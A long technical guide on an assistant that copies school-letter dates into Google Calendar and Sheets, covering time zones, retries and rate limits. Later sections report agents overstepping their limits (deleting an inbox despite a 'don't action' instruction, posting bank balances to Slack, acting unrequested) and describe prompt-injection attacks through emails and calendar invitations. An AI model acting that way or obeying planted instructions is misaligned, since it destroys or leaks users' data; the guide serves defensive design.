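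Relative dates need a starting point. "Next Friday" in a school's letter depends on when the school wrote it, which may be a week before the parent uploads it. When a user types "next Friday" in the chat, the model needs today's date. A sample agent from Google includes the date in the model's instructions, but the code reads the server's clock only once, when the agent starts, so after a week of running the date is a week old. The date can also be a day off from the start if the server is in another time zone. The backend should work out the date for each request, in the user's time zone.

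### Time zones and clock changes

Software can record a local time with either a fixed offset from UTC or a named zone such as `Europe/London`, which includes the rules for clock changes. Either works for a single event if the offset is right on that date. A repeating event that crosses a clock change needs the named zone.

Suppose the family lives in Britain and the letter lists choir practice every Tuesday at 15:30, starting on 12 January. British time equals UTC in January, so a backend might store the practice as 15:30 UTC and repeat it weekly. After British clocks go forward on 28 March 2027, the calendar shows choir at 16:30, and a parent who relies on it arrives an hour late. The entries before that date are correct, so someone who checks only the first few won't notice the error.

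According to Google, the ordinary Calendar API requires a named time zone for recurring events and uses it to work out each repetition. Google tells models using the MCP tool to pass the local time without an offset or named zone unless the user has stated one, and the server works out the user's time zone.

That instruction is recent. In August, the example start time in Google's reference for the tool still ended in Z, which marks UTC. A model that wrote the start of sports day as `09:30:00Z` could put it at 10:30 British summer time if the server treated the time as UTC. Integrators who wrote their prompts and tests in the summer should check them against the current reference.

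A repeating series must also include its exceptions. If there's no choir at half-term, the model can exclude that date with `EXDATE`, the standard calendar notation for this. Otherwise the calendar shows a practice while the school is closed.

### All-day events and deadlines

The letter gives half-term as Monday 15 to Friday 19 February. Google Calendar excludes an event's end date, so the end date must be Saturday 20 February, the day after the break ends. If the model enters 19 February, the calendar will show the break ending on Thursday, and the parents may have no childcare on Friday.

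It's safer to have the model record the last day as written in the letter and have code add one day. The code can also reject any all-day event whose end isn't later than its start. When the backend reads the event back, it has to subtract the added day before comparing the end date with the letter.

A deadline such as "Return trip forms by 5 February" has no start time or duration, so an all-day entry is the natural choice. Google treats new events as busy time by default, but the integrator can set `availability` to free so that the deadline doesn't make the whole day look busy. On a shared calendar, changes to reminders affect only the acting user's view. If the uploading parent asks the assistant to "remind us both", only that parent gets the new reminder, and the other has to set their own.

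### Comparing the letter with the calendar

Before writing, the backend should fetch the family calendar's existing events for the period the letter covers. It should use `list_events` from Google's MCP server, which accepts any calendar and returns every event that matches a time range. The server's `search_events` tool searches by meaning but covers only the user's primary calendar, so it would miss everything on the family calendar, and the assistant might conclude that nothing was there.

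If the calendar already has an entry with the same title, date and time, the new one is almost certainly a duplicate, so code can skip it. Some duplicates are less obvious. For example, the other parent may have entered "School closed" on a day that the letter calls a staff training day. A model can suggest that these are the same event, but the backend shouldn't overwrite or delete a person's entry on that basis. It can show the user both side by side and ask. The comparison will miss any event that the other parent put in a private calendar the assistant can't see.

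### How the MCP server differs from the Calendar API

The ordinary Calendar API has several features that make writes safer. Google's Calendar MCP server lacks most of them, so integrators that switch to it for the February deadline will need substitutes:

| Problem | Calendar API | Substitute with the MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| A retry creates a duplicate | The integrator chooses the event's ID | List existing events before retrying |
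| An update overwrites a newer edit | Version tags | Fetch the event again just before the update |
| Software can't find the events it made | Private properties | Save the returned IDs, or put a reference in the description |
| Nobody knows where an entry came from | A source title and link | Quote the letter in the description, or attach the file |
| The date is provisional | A "tentative" status | Write "to be confirmed" in the title |

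### Retrying without creating duplicates

Suppose the backend sends all 40 calls during a network problem. Google creates the events, but its replies don't arrive before the backend's time limit. To the backend, this looks the same as 40 failures. If it sends everything again, the family calendar ends up with 80 entries.

With the Calendar API, the integrator can prevent this by giving each event an ID before the first attempt. Google's *Create events* recommends this in case an operation fails after it has succeeded in Google's systems. The ID must be unique within the calendar and have 5 to 1,024 characters, using only digits and the lowercase letters a to v. If the backend retries with the same ID, Google can respond with error 409, which means that the ID already exists and so the first attempt worked.

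Google's *Handle API errors* suggests responding to this error by generating a new ID if the caller wants a new event, or by updating the existing one. After a timeout, a new ID would create a duplicate, so the backend should fetch the existing event and compare it with the plan.

A random ID works if the backend saves it before sending the event. The integrator can also derive the ID from the letter. Fedorova, in *Improving the Google Calendar API*, noted that the permitted characters can encode almost any content. For example:

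```
key = calendar ID + fingerprint of the letter + line number
id  = base32hex(SHA-256(key)), in lowercase, without padding
```

The formula always turns the same input into the same ID, so uploading the same file twice causes 40 conflicts rather than 40 duplicates. Its input should be the letter, not the model's output, because the model may title an event "Museum trip" one day and "Year 4 trip" the next.

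Google doesn't guarantee that it will detect every repeated ID when an event is created, because its system is spread over many machines. The backend should still check the calendar afterwards. Google also keeps deleted events for some time with the status "cancelled", so if a parent deletes the museum trip and uploads the letter again, the old ID may still be in use. The backend should ask before restoring an event that somebody removed.

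The MCP tool has no field for an ID, and Google labels it as not idempotent, so repeating a call can have a further effect. After a timeout, the backend should wait briefly, list the family calendar's events for the relevant dates and resend only what is missing. Two runs can still create duplicate events if an email triggers the task just as a parent uploads the paper copy, because both may find the calendar empty and fill it. The integrator can avoid this by letting only one run at a time write to a calendar.

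### Updating an event somebody else has edited

Suppose the school sends a revised letter in May that moves the start of sports day from 9:30 to 10:00. The assistant reads the event and prepares the change, but before it writes, the other parent changes the location to "Main hall if wet". If the assistant then sends back its whole copy of the event, it erases that edit.

The Calendar API prevents this with an etag, a version tag that changes whenever the event changes. The backend sends the last tag it saw in the `If-Match` header. If the tag is out of date, Google refuses the update with error 412. The backend can then fetch the new version and reapply its change. Google's *Get specific versions of resources* includes sample code that does this for an event's title, with a comment that real applications may need more complex logic. For instance, if the other parent had also changed the start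 time, the backend would have to ask which time is right.

Google's `update_event` tool has no field for a version tag. It leaves unset fields unchanged, so an assistant that sends only a new start time won't change the location. But if the other parent has just changed the start time, the assistant would overwrite that change without warning. Fetching the event immediately before the update makes this less likely, though the other parent could still make a change between the fetch and the update.

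Sending only the changed field can also cause an error. If the assistant updates only the start time, Google keeps the event's duration the same. Sports day originally ran from 9:30 to 12:00, so moving the start to 10:00 moves the end to 12:30, but the end time in the revised letter is still 12:00. The assistant has to send both times.

### Marking the assistant's events

To correct its entries later, the assistant needs a way to find them. The Calendar API lets an application attach hidden labels, which Google calls extended properties, to an event. A private property belongs to one calendar's copy of the event, while guests can see and edit a shared one. The backend could label every entry with `letter=2027-spring` and later retrieve all events with that label.

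According to Google's *Extended properties*, a search for two private properties returns events that match either of them. A cleanup routine that searched for `madeBy=assistant` and `letter=2027-spring` would find every event the assistant had ever made on that calendar. Combining both values in a single private property avoids this.

It's better to store the source passage in the integrator's own database, with a short reference in the event, than in these properties. Google silently truncates any value longer than 1,024 characters, so an integrator could lose the end of a long passage without knowing it. Google also silently drops any property whose name is longer than 44 characters.

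A line in a calendar entry's description, such as "From the school letter, line 17: Thursday 03/04/2027", lets the other parent see where the entry came from. Hidden properties don't work for this because parents can't see them in their calendar. Adding the line also works through the MCP tool.

### Guests and notification emails

The two interfaces have opposite defaults for guest emails. The Calendar API's `sendUpdates` setting sends none by default, although Google warns that some might still go out. The MCP tools' `notificationLevel` setting defaults to notifying all attendees of both new events and updates. If an integrator moves from the API to the MCP server without changing this setting, the assistant could start emailing guests it had not emailed before. If it corrected all 40 entries, Grandma could get 40 emails on top of her invitations.

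Setting the level to `NONE` stops the emails, but the events still appear on each guest's primary calendar. The assistant should leave the guest list empty for dates that only the parents need, since the other parent already sees the entries on the shared calendar. The backend can enforce this by rejecting any call that includes attendees the user didn't name.

### Partial failure and rate limits

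The Calendar API lets an integrator put up to 1,000 calls in one batch request, but some can fail while others succeed. For example, a batch of 40 writes can produce 37 events and three errors. According to Google's *Send batch requests*, each call gets its own status, and Google may carry out the calls in any order. The backend therefore needs to track every entry separately, including those whose outcome it doesn't know.

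What it should do next depends on the error. With the Calendar API, the main cases are:

| Response | Meaning | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | The request is invalid | Correct it, because repeating it won't help |
| 401 | The access token has expired or is invalid | Get a new token and try again |
| 403 or 429, with a rate-limit reason | Too many requests | Wait, then retry with longer and longer pauses |
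| 409, duplicate | The ID already exists | Fetch that event and compare it with the plan |
| 412 | The event has changed since the backend read it | Fetch it again and reapply the change |
| 500, or no reply | The outcome may be unknown | Retry with the same ID, or list events first |

Code 403 can also mean that the user lacks permission, so the backend has to read the stated reason as well as the number.

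Adding the events from one family's letter stays well within Google's limits. Google's *Usage limits* lists a limit of 600 API requests a minute for each user of a project. The MCP server has a similar limit of 600 cost units. Creating an event uses one unit and deleting one uses ten, so adding 40 events would use 40 units and removing them would use 400. Google may also slow down rapid writes to a single calendar and doesn't publish the threshold, so a short pause between calls is sensible.

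Larger jobs can reach the limits. If 300 families used the same integrator and all received the letter by email at 11:00, their assistants could send 12,000 creation requests within a minute, which is more than the 10,000 allowed for a whole project. A random delay for each family would spread out the requests. The earlier example of a school adding 40 dates to 60 teachers' calendars would take about four minutes at the standard rate, because Google by default counts all 2,400 requests against the service account.

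Google recommends exponential backoff between retries. The backend waits about one second after the first failure, then two, then four, up to a limit that is typically 32 or 64 seconds. It adds a random delay of up to a second each time so that many clients don't all retry at once. It should eventually stop retrying. If three of the 40 entries still fail, the parent is usually better off with 37 correct entries and a clear list of the missing three than with an empty calendar.

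### Reading back and reporting

After writing, the backend can fetch each new event with `get_event`, and it should specify the family calendar's ID. If the model left out `calendarId` and the event went into the parent's own calendar, the lookup fails and reveals the mistake.

Google can return the times in the record in a different display time zone from the one the backend sent, so code should compare the moments and not the text. For example, `09:30+01:00` and `08:30Z` are the same moment. This check can also reveal an account set to the wrong time zone. If the parent moved from Paris to London and never changed the setting, sports day would come back as 9:30 in Paris, an hour earlier than it should be.

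The backend should then build the report from its own records. The report might show 37 entries added, two already in the calendar and one that needs an answer from the parent, along with the relevant line from the letter. The model can phrase this for the parent, but code should supply the numbers and the list.

### Writing to Google Sheets

Suppose the parent also wants the letter's payment deadlines in a spreadsheet. The Sheets API can handle the same text differently depending on which input option the integrator chooses. `RAW` stores the text exactly as sent, while `USER_ENTERED` treats it as if someone had typed it into a cell. In Google's example, "=1+2" stays as text under `RAW` but becomes a formula under `USER_ENTERED`.

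Ordinary letters can cause errors this way, and attackers can exploit it. A line that begins "=> bring a packed lunch" would become a broken formula, and a phone number could lose its leading zero. "03/04/2027" becomes a date according to the spreadsheet's regional settings, so a British spreadsheet would show 3 April even if the backend had already interpreted it as 4 March.

`RAW` avoids these conversions but leaves the date as text, which Sheets can't sort or calculate with properly. The backend can send the date as a number instead, because Sheets stores dates as a count of days. For example, 4 March 2027 is 46450, and the cell needs a date format to show it as a date. `RAW` is the safer choice for titles and notes.

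Google's Sheets MCP server has separate tools for writing values (`update_values`) and formulas (`update_formulas`). An integrator that never needs formulas can leave `update_formulas` out of the model's tool list. Google lists no option to choose between raw and interpreted input for `update_values`, so the integrator should test how that tool handles text that begins with an equals sign.

Retries can create duplicates in Sheets, as they can in Calendar. The Sheets API's `append` method adds data after the last row of a table, so a retry can add the same deadline again. The backend can safely repeat a write to a fixed range such as `A2:C2`, unless somebody has inserted a row above it between attempts.

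## How automatic writes go wrong without an attacker

An assistant can read all 40 dates correctly and still do something the parent didn't want. It might email the teacher as well, or put the dates in a calendar that other families can see. Checks on dates and times don't catch these mistakes, because the data is correct.

| What goes wrong | Example with the school letter | What the family would notice | What would prevent it |
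|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant does more than the user asked | It adds the 40 dates and deletes last year's | Changes that match no line of the letter | A tool list without deletion, and a cap on the number of writes |
| It picks the wrong destination | It uses a calendar shared with other families | Nothing on the family calendar, or a puzzled message from another parent | A calendar ID that the parent chooses once and the backend enforces |
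| It loses an instruction | It adds the dates although the parent asked to see the list first | Entries that appear before the parent has answered | A block on writes, stored outside the conversation |
| It carries on after a stop instruction | It adds 25 more entries after the parent types "stop" | Entries created later than the message | A stop control that acts on the backend |

### Doing more than the user asked

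Over-reach often starts with a loosely worded request. If a user says "Sort out the school dates" instead of "Add these dates to the family calendar", the model has to decide whether to also delete old entries, invite Grandma or write to the school about a clash.

An agent can make an unwanted write even when the request is narrow. An engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information reports that the agent then posted a reply in the forum without approval. The reply should have gone only to the engineer, according to Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, which quotes The Verge. An employee acted on the reply's incorrect advice, and staff could briefly see sensitive data they weren't authorised to see. Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data.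 The agent didn't need a posting tool to analyse the question, and without one it could only have sent its answer to the engineer.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, describe over-reach as a matter of costs. Let θ be the model's estimate of the probability that the request needs a particular tool. Leaving out a needed tool costs c⁻, and calling an unneeded one costs c⁺. Calling the tool has the lower expected cost when θc⁻ is greater than (1 − θ)c⁺, which rearranges to:

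```
call the tool if  θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻)
```

If a model behaves as though skipping a necessary call were four times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the threshold is 1/5, so the model will call any tool with more than a 20% chance of being necessary. The researchers use this formula to organise their results and don't claim that it describes what happens inside a language model.

For writes, an unwanted action is often worse than a missing one. If an unwanted email to the teacher is nine times as bad as a missing one, the assistant should send the email only when it is more than 90% sure that the request calls for it. A model that uses one low threshold for everything will look things up about as often as it should, but send far too often.

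### What OverAct measured

OverAct, the benchmark in that paper, covers eight areas, including banking, healthcare, travel, and email and calendars, with six tools in each. It has 240 tasks, each worded in three ways (precise, moderate and vague), for a total of 720 requests. For each task, two annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy a literal reading of the request. The score compares the tools a model calls with that set, so no second model has to judge the result.

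Annotators decided that "Give me an update on my finances" needs only the current account balance. In one run, a model also fetched the savings balance, recent transactions, bank cards and account details, making five calls instead of one.

The researchers tested seven models between June and August 2026: three versions of Qwen, two of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code. The main score was the number of tools called divided by the number needed. All seven averaged more than 1.0, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The overall average was 1.72, or about 0.7 unneeded calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also missed a fifth of the calls it should have made, so its low score doesn't mean it was careful.

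Wording made the biggest difference. With precise requests the models called almost exactly the tools they needed, and with vague ones they called 2.7 times as many. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had no measurable effect. The ratio of tools called to tools needed rose as the number of available tools went from 4 to 24, then levelled off, probably because most of the later additions were unrelated to the request. In a separate test with closely related tools and less precise requests, two models averaged a ratio of 3.60 with 10 tools and 4.21 with 15. An integrator can therefore reduce over-reach by removing tools that resemble the right one, and Google's nine calendar tools are quite similar to each other.

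Smart-home requests had the highest ratio of the eight areas, at 2.37. Email and calendar requests had the lowest, at 1.27, which is mildly reassuring for the school letter. But the example tools in the paper only retrieve data, so an extra call exposes information without changing anything. OverAct therefore doesn't show whether a model that fetches an extra bank balance would be more careful about deleting an event. None of the seven models it tested comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

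Annotators put themselves in the user's place and judged 340 of the extra calls. They called 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. For vague requests the unwanted share fell to 64%, since a person who asks for "an update" may well want more than one number.

### Asking the model to hold back

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the prompt, which they worded five different ways. Without the instruction, the models called 1.72 tools for each one they needed.

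| Added instruction | Tools called per tool needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Ask one question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |
| Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
| Do only what the user explicitly asked | 1.42 | 89% |
| First restate what the user is asking for | 1.74 | 96% |

The exact list worked best, but somebody has to know in advance which tools the task needs. When the list included spare tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. An integrator can write an exact list for a feature that only imports school letters (find the calendar, list its events, create new ones), but not for an assistant that takes any request.

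Asking a question looks worse in the table than it would be in practice, because nobody in the benchmark answers and every question counts as a failure to act. A parent would reply. The assistant is much more restrained when the user words the request precisely, but having the model reword a vague request for itself didn't help at all.

The researchers' method, SelfAudit, has the model list the calls it plans, link each to specific words in the request, and remove those it can't link. On moderate and vague requests, it cut the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68 across four models, but the share of needed tools that the models called also fell, from 94% to 89%. Most of the reduction came from removing calls, since a version that did only that cut the ratio to 1.74. A version that only justified the calls raised the ratio to 2.42. If an integrator has the model explain each change but never drop any,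 the parent may get more changes, each with a plausible reason.

### Sending the right data to the wrong place

In October 2026, the tech founder Shane Mac wrote on X that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack "as me." *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) identifies the agent as a Grok Bot, one of the always-on agents that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched in August.

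*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells the case from a Business Insider report. Mac had set up a personal "CFO" agent with read-only access to his bank accounts to report on them every month. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his agents called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team". His head of product wrote to him, assuming he had meant to post the company's balance. When Mac complained to the agent, it replied that it would check the channel and delete the message if it was still up.

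The agent probably chose the wrong channel because the names were similar. A personal finance agent could post in the company's Slack because Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, also traces the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer.

Grok Bot is designed so that all of a user's Bots share one computer. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents this computer as an advantage, because jobs continue when the user steps away. The product's documentation is more cautious, according to *Grok Bot explained*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI. Every Bot can use the files, browser sessions and command-line credentials on the computer, and the documentation warns against treating separate Bots as a security boundary. Deleting a Bot doesn't remove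 its sign-ins. A user who creates a "CFO" Bot and an "assistant" Bot could easily assume that each has its own credentials.

The read-only permission worked, since nothing in Mac's bank accounts changed. The leak required one connection that could read private data and another that could publish it. Someone who reviews permissions one at a time will miss that combination. If five agents have one connection each, there are five agent-connection pairs to review, but if they all share all five connections, there are 25.

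Slack would not have shown an error, because the post was valid and came from a signed-in user. The first sign of the mistake was a message from a colleague, who assumed it was human error because the post carried Mac's name.

Separate credentials would have prevented the leak even if the agent had confused the two names, since it would have had no access to Slack. Mac's software could also have prevented it by storing the private chat's ID and blocking the report from being sent anywhere else. Mac responded by disconnecting everything, including Google, his calendars, banking and payments, which is effective but also gives up whatever the agents were useful for.

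A family can run into the same problem. Suppose the parent can edit both "Family" and "Year 4 Families", a calendar that 30 households use. A model looking for "the family calendar" could pick either, and the wrong choice would show this family's payment deadlines and parents' evening slots to the other households. If the parent selects the right calendar once from a list, the model doesn't have to interpret the name again.

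An assistant can also send correct information to the wrong person in an ordinary message. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Meta's Muse assistant gave out a YouTuber's home address without permission, and a stranger turned up.

### Losing an instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In early 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home, to help with her email. It scanned a small test inbox and suggested what to archive or delete, and this worked for weeks.

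She then gave it her real inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked for the same kind of suggestions and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. On 23 February she wrote that she had run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". She ended the agent's processes there by hand. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted the entire inbox.

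Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces older material in a session with a shorter summary when the model's context window fills up. The context window is the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once, and it has to hold the user's instructions as well as everything the agent has read. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

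A summary might accurately record that the user wants to clear out old mail and that the agent has found 300 messages to delete. But if it leaves out the instruction to wait, deleting the messages looks like the obvious next step.

This is Yue's own diagnosis. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. Compaction is the most likely cause, though a leftover instruction could have contributed.

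She couldn't have found the problem in her weeks of testing, because the test inbox was too small to fill the context window. Integrators should therefore test with the longest input they expect. For a school, that might be a 60-page handbook with the 40 dates scattered through it.

Compaction removed Yue's rule but not the agent's ability to delete email, because the rule was a sentence in the context and the mailbox access was stored outside it. If the limit had been enforced outside the context, the agent could still have suggested deletions but not carried them out. The simplest way to do this is to give the agent read-only access while it prepares its suggestions and have the backend unlock deletion only after the user approves.

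After the deletions, the agent acknowledged that it had broken her instruction and reported saving a hard rule to its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting. The rule might survive the next compaction, but the model would still have to read and follow it.

An agent can break a rule even when it still has access to it. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes a coding agent in the program Cursor that deleted company data while the founder, Jeremy Crane, was watching. Asked why, the agent quoted its rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and added that it had "violated every principle" it was given. This answer is weak evidence about the cause, since the model wrote it afterwards in response to an angry question, but it does suggest that the agent still had access to the rule.

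In OverAct, unlike in these two cases, the models followed the rule almost perfectly, even though its exact tool list was also just text in a prompt. However, each OverAct task is one short request with the rule right beside it, while Yue's session filled the context window. Instructions in a prompt work most of the time, which is good enough for a preference such as putting the child's name first in each title, but the backend should enforce a limit such as "delete nothing", where a failure would be harmful.

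### Carrying on after a stop instruction

A parent who sees the first wrong entry appear will probably type "stop" in the chat. That message is also just text for the model to read, and the model may not read it until it has finished its current step. By then it may have handed all 40 calls to the backend, which will send them even if the model then reads the message. It isn't clear which of these failures, if either, kept Yue's agent running, but the control that finally worked didn't depend on the model.

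A reliable stop button sets a flag on the backend, which checks it before sending each call. The button should work from a phone, because people often notice a problem while away from their computer. It is also more useful when the backend spaces out the writes. If the backend sends 40 entries at one a second and the parent presses stop after 15 seconds, 25 entries never reach the calendar. If it sends all 40 in one batch request, they will already have been sent by then.

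Google's rate limits leave little time to stop an agent. They allow about 60 deletions a minute through the MCP server, so an agent could remove a whole year of school dates in about a minute. As a fallback, the parent can remove the assistant's access in the Google Account settings, which blocks further changes even if the agent keeps running.

Some agents also work on a schedule that the chat doesn't control. Heaton describes a test by NewCore, which sells software for controlling AI agents and had given Grok Bot to its staff. Over five days in November, two bots made 31 requests to calendars, email, Slack and other services while nobody was talking to the bots. One owner turned down the bot's proposed daily morning check-in four times, but the requests continued, and none appeared in the bot's chat history.

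All 31 were requests to read, and no data got through because NewCore's system held each one for approval and nobody approved any. NewCore has a commercial interest in the finding, and declining a morning check-in isn't quite the same as telling an agent not to access the mailbox. Still, the owner couldn't tell from the chat that the refusals had changed nothing. The maker told NewCore that background check-ins were a built-in feature. On 12 November, the maker added an administrator setting that turns them off, though they are on by default.

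A better design would treat the refusal as a change to the schedule, and list scheduled tasks on a settings page where the user can cancel them. If a family's assistant checks for new school letters every morning, the parents should be able to switch that task off there without relying on the model to stop.

### What incidents can show about frequency

These cases don't show how often automatic writes go wrong. Calculating a rate requires the number of failures and the number of attempts, and nobody has published either for connected email and calendar accounts. The known failures are also skewed toward newsworthy ones. Journalists will cover a safety director who loses her inbox to an AI agent, but they won't hear from a parent who has to delete three stray calendar entries. Small failures are almost certainly much more common than the news suggests.

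Famous failures can look more common than they are because several articles may describe the same incident. Windows Central, Goldman and ICAEW all cover the deletion of emails from Yue's inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* covers it too, as an entry in an incident monitor whose AI-generated summaries link to news articles.

Large US banks have detected outside AI agents in customers' accounts, some of them attempting actions that appear to be independent of the customer's instructions, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026). A bank sees the attempted action but not the customer's conversation with the agent, so it can't easily tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions or the customer made an unusual request.

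An incident is good evidence that a failure can happen. One deleted inbox is reason enough not to rely on an instruction in the chat as the only protection against deletion, but it isn't enough to tell whether OpenClaw is more dangerous than Grok Bot, or whether either is worse than a careless human assistant.

Benchmarks count attempts, but in artificial conditions, so OverAct's average of 1.72 doesn't show what share of calendar writes is unwanted. Zhang and colleagues also point to OverEager-Gen, a 2026 benchmark by Qu and colleagues that tests whether coding agents take actions outside a harmless task. This is closer to testing for unwanted writes, though it involves files on a computer, not mailboxes and calendars.

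An integrator can measure its own rate of unwanted writes by running the assistant on copies of real accounts and counting every write that nobody requested. A short trial without failures doesn't show that the rate is low. If an assistant handles n letters without an unwanted write, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 30 such letters, the rate could still be one in ten, and lowering that upper limit to one in a hundred takes 300.

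The trial tasks also have to be as long as the real ones. Goldman quotes a warning from Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. By the same calculation as for the letter's fields, it would get all 20 right in 36% of runs.

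## Attacks through incoming content and stolen tokens

An attacker can cause unwanted writes by sending the user an email or invitation that contains instructions and waiting for the assistant to read it. An attacker can also steal the tokens the integrator stores, which give access to the account without going through the assistant.

### How an email can give orders

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an assistant reads, such as an email. The assistant may mistake these instructions for the user's. This works because a language model receives the user's request, the text of an email and the results of tool calls as one sequence of text. Integrators label the parts, and developers train models to follow the user and treat the rest as information. Training makes this behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it.

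Suppose the parent asks the assistant to look through the inbox for school dates. One email, sent by a stranger, looks like a school letter but contains an instruction to delete every calendar event in June. If the model obeys, it calls `delete_event`, and the backend attaches the parent's token. The request passes all of Google's checks because they test whether the parent is allowed to delete the events, not whether the parent asked to.

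Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act for them. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define the problem in terms of what the user wanted. If T(q) is the smallest set of actions, including their arguments, that fulfils a request q, then any action outside T(q) is an escalation, even if the user's account permits it. However, T(q) is not available to any software in advance. If it were, the integrator could run only those actions.

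An assistant's exposure to attack depends on who can put text in front of it. A stranger can't easily tamper with a paper letter in a child's school bag, but anyone who knows the parent's email address can send a message. Google advises users of its MCP servers to avoid having an AI application process emails or documents from unverified sources. That advice is sound for a single suspicious file, but an assistant that searches the inbox will come across strangers' messages even if the user doesn't want it to.

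### The Gemini invitation study

The best-known demonstration of an attack on a household assistant is *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025). The researchers attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject of an email or a shared document. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as what was on that week, Gemini read the planted text along with the real events.

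They describe 14 scenarios in five classes:

| Class | What happens | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The text affects one conversation | Abusive messages, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The text changes what the assistant remembers about the user | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The assistant misuses the service that supplied the text | Deleting or adding calendar events |
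| Automatic agent invocation | The text leads the assistant to use a different service | Opening windows, turning on a boiler, switching lights |
| Automatic app invocation | The assistant opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video, leaking meetings, leaking emails, spreading a worm |

Not all 14 were new demonstrations. The researchers relied on another researcher's earlier work for disinformation, and they describe the worm as something an attacker could build from the email leak.

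The calendar scenario is the clearest example of writing to a Google account. Gemini deleted an event after the user asked it to read out the week's schedule, and the researchers could also make it add one. The smart-home scenarios changed things outside the account, and planting a false memory changed the assistant. The leaks of meetings and emails did not require writing to the calendar or mailbox, because Gemini could both read private data and open an attacker's web page. The bank balance posted in Slack leaked through a similar combination.

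The researchers rated the risks by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a car security standard. They scored each scenario's impact on the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the highest score. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, opportunity, inside knowledge, preparation time and user involvement that the attack needs. By their criteria, a typical attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which averages 2.5, and an average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". They then used a table to combine impact and likelihood into a risk level.

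The researchers rated video streaming, opened windows, leaked emails and the worm as critical. They rated deleting events as only a medium risk because they assumed that a user could easily put a meeting back. A parent who never notices that sports day is missing can't do that, so the rating seems too low for a calendar that people rely on without checking. According to the abstract, 73% of the threats were high risk or worse, but the paper's list has 10 out of 14, or 71%.

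The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to attempt. The study doesn't report how many attempts failed, so it shows that these attacks worked on Gemini in early 2025 but not how often.

The researchers informed Google on 22 February 2025 and published in August. In between, Google required confirmation for more sensitive actions, improved its removal of suspicious links and added classifiers that look for malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks and variations of them, and says the defences held. Nassi and colleagues also estimated that a set of defences they recommend would lower the average likelihood score to 1.17, just below the cut-off of 1.2 for "unlikely", and leave no scenario above medium risk. These scores are judgments about how hard an attacker would have to work, not results of new attacks.

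### How often attacks succeed now

Newer models resist injection much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23%. Malicious text that arrives through a tool is harder to resist than a direct attack, in which the user types the malicious instruction. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

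OpenAI's attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models, so Astra had already been trained against similar attacks. An outside test was less reassuring. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks in coding, tool use and computer use, and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

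The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send more than one email. In February 2026 figures reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The same model can therefore be much easier to attack in some products than in others.

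An attacker can also send the same email to many people. If 100,000 assistants read it and 0.21% follow its instructions, which is Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's tests, the attack would succeed about 210 times. This is only an illustration, because real attacks may succeed at a higher or lower rate than the test attacks.

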